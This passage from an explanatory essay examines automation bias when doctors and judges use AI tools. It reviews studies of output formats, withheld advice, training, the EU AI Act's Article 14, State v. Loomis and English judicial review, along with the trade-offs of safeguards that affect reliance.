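Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's mistakes. That fits the comparison with the list of five but not the comparison with the single diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both formats. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct advice a little more often, and they also received more of it. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't.

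The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, with 94.0% correct for step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% for the list and 89.6% for the single diagnosis. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, and a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. It seems that the reasoning did no harm, but that it has not been shown to help radiologists catch errors.

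The poor result for the list of five is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop thinking about what isn't on it. The list was also wrong in more cases than the other formats (its top entry was right only 65% of the time), so the 63–80% comes partly from different cases, which may explain some of the gap.

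### Prompts, defeaters and withheld advice

Designers can also add steps that interrupt quick acceptance, to try to make people reason at the moment of decision. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and one example is having people make their own judgement before they see the software's. Another proposal, "evaluative AI", is for software to set out the evidence for and against each option without recommending any. But radiologists' reliance on the list of five suggests that people may not weigh the alternatives they are shown, especially if the software has ranked them.

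A more targeted design would present a defeater, a reason to stop relying on the output in this particular case. For the defendant who stole a jacket, the report could include the note "This score counts two missed hearings. It does not take into account why he missed them." The judge would then know what to ask. Qazi and colleagues' red light is a cruder defeater, because it casts doubt on a recommendation without showing what is wrong with it. It is also the only one of these that the trials above tested on professionals. The more specific message follows from the philosophical account of which reasons a score can replace. It is easy to write for a tool with nine inputs, but it would be much harder to write for a neural network, whose developers may not know what it has left out.

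McLaughlin and Spiess work out mathematically what happens if a tool gives no recommendation when it is unsure. They expect two benefits. The judge can infer that the case is a close one, and faces no penalty for disagreeing with the tool because it has made no recommendation.

Their example of a judge and a tool that each receive a random number between 0 and 1 shows how large each benefit might be. In the original version, the tool recommends detention if its number is above 1/2 and release otherwise. Suppose it instead recommends detention above 2/3, release below 1/3, and otherwise outputs "don't know". The table gives the judge's mistakes per 1,000 cases. In the bottom row, a mistake made against a recommendation is twice as bad for the judge as any other.

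| | Always recommends | "Don't know" in the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for disagreeing | 125 | 83 |
| Penalty for disagreeing | 139 | 90 |

Withholding advice in the middle third prevents about 49 mistakes with the penalty and about 42 without it. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from the extra information in "don't know", and relief from pressure prevents only another 7 or 8 mistakes. A tool that printed its actual number would give a judge even more information, but the judge might treat a high number as a recommendation to detain, which would bring the penalty back.

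McLaughlin and Spiess also show that, under some mathematical conditions, a tool should give a recommendation less often if disagreeing with it would be especially bad for the user. For example, a tool for judges who fear newspaper stories about released defendants would recommend detention only in clearer cases.

All this assumes that the judge knows why there is no recommendation. On a busy ward, clinicians could easily mistake a blank space for an all-clear, which is how omission errors happen. The screen would have to show that the system is uncertain. The work is purely theoretical, and the Dane County trial didn't test it, because staff there withheld the risk score at random rather than when it was uncertain.

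### Training

Courses on the weaknesses of AI are probably the easiest safeguard to introduce, but they don't seem to be enough on their own. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians with 20 hours of such training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In the second trial, everyone had at least 10 hours of training, and those given the cues still scored higher, so training alone had left room for improvement. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so a course may well have some effect that the trials couldn't detect.

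### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, as well as much medical AI. Under the EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as those in courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

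Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trials had taken courses on evaluating AI output critically, so they presumably knew it could mislead them. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a training module and an override button, and still have doctors who rarely examine patients themselves.

In the United States, the leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS risk score at sentencing, because the company that makes the tool kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to use the scores but set conditions. Any report containing a score must include warnings, among them that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's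 population, and that studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The warnings give the same general reasons for doubt for every defendant, so they don't help a judge decide which scores to distrust, and someone who reads them daily will probably stop noticing them. They could even increase trust in the scores. In experiments by Dzindolet's group, people trusted an automated aid more once they had learned why it made mistakes.

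The duty to explain the sentence is more demanding, because it requires the judge to consider something other than the score. But judges can nearly always cite another factor, such as the seriousness of the crime. A judge who chose prison because of the score could honestly list other reasons that also support prison, and an appeal court could not tell whether the judge would have reached the same sentence without the score.

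English law approaches the problem through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body made a decision lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify three principles that might apply to officials who rely too much on software. Officials must not "fetter" their discretion, which they would do by following a prompt without thinking. They must also take relevant considerations into account and make adequate enquiries into the facts. Kazim and Tomlinson note that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

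The rule against fettering discretion is much older than decision-support software. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, the 1970 case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite for it, a minister had refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let a colleague decide. A claimant therefore doesn't need to prove that people defer to computers in particular. This helps claimants because, in three Dutch studies that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, with 2,854 participants in total, people were no more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert.

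Proving that an official has surrendered their judgement is difficult, except when the written decision visibly ignores an important fact, in which case it doesn't matter whether software was the cause. The hard cases involve a habit of deferring to the software that develops gradually across an office. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the best evidence to be data on how often officials depart from the system's prompts, but public bodies often don't collect such data in enough detail or don't publish them.

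None of these rules sets a measurable standard of independent judgement for doctors or judges. The closest requirement in Article 14 covers the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether both people signed off on the match, but not whether the second person examined it.

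A minimum override rate would be a bad way to fill this gap, because a doctor could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. An average rate can also hide differences in how people treat recommendations about different groups. In one of the Dutch studies, participants were more likely to act on a teacher's low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. A better standard would require a hospital to record doctors' judgements before they see the advice in a sample of cases. The hospital would then report how often doctors gave up correct answers for wrong advice and how often they accepted correct advice that contradicted them. Courts could do much less of this, because they never learn what most jailed defendants would have done if released.

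### Losing good advice along with bad

Reporting only the first of those rates would encourage hospitals to make their doctors suspicious of everything. Whether suspicion pays depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree. Let $D_s$ be the number of disagreements in which the system is right and $D_u$ the number in which the user is right. Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of helpful switches by $a$ and the share of harmful switches by $b$, and that one harmful switch is as bad as $w$ missed corrections. The safeguard is worth having if

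$$w \, b \, D_u > a \, D_s$$

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with citations to medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the citations supported the answer, and this greatly affected what they did.

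| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

If a safeguard made physicians as wary of every answer as they were of answers without supporting citations, then at these rates it would prevent about 13 harmful switches and about 52 helpful ones. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful switch were at least about four times as bad as a missed correction. That may be true when the wrong answer leads to a dangerous drug, but it is unlikely to be true of every question about a rash. This is only a rough guide, because citations were not randomly assigned and the questions without supporting ones may have differed in other ways.

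In the right-hand column, where no citation seemed to support the model's answer, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice 92% of the time. But the model was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, and the physicians accepted its answer in only 17 of the 50. They would have got more answers right by deferring every time, so the 92% alone is a misleading measure of independent judgement.

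A safeguard that only makes people more or less trusting of an AI system will always reduce one kind of error, either following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice, while increasing the other. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an admission test for law schools, with an AI system's help. Showing them the system's probabilities along with its prediction raised their recovery from wrong predictions from 27.5% to 35.0%, but lowered their agreement with correct ones from 62.5% to 55.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 48.5% to 47.0%.

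Explanations by a language model did better on both measures, with readers recovering from 47.5% of wrong predictions and agreeing with 89.2% of correct ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. However, an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A doctor can check a description of a scan in the same way, but if the explanation never mentions a swollen calf, she has to examine the leg to find it.
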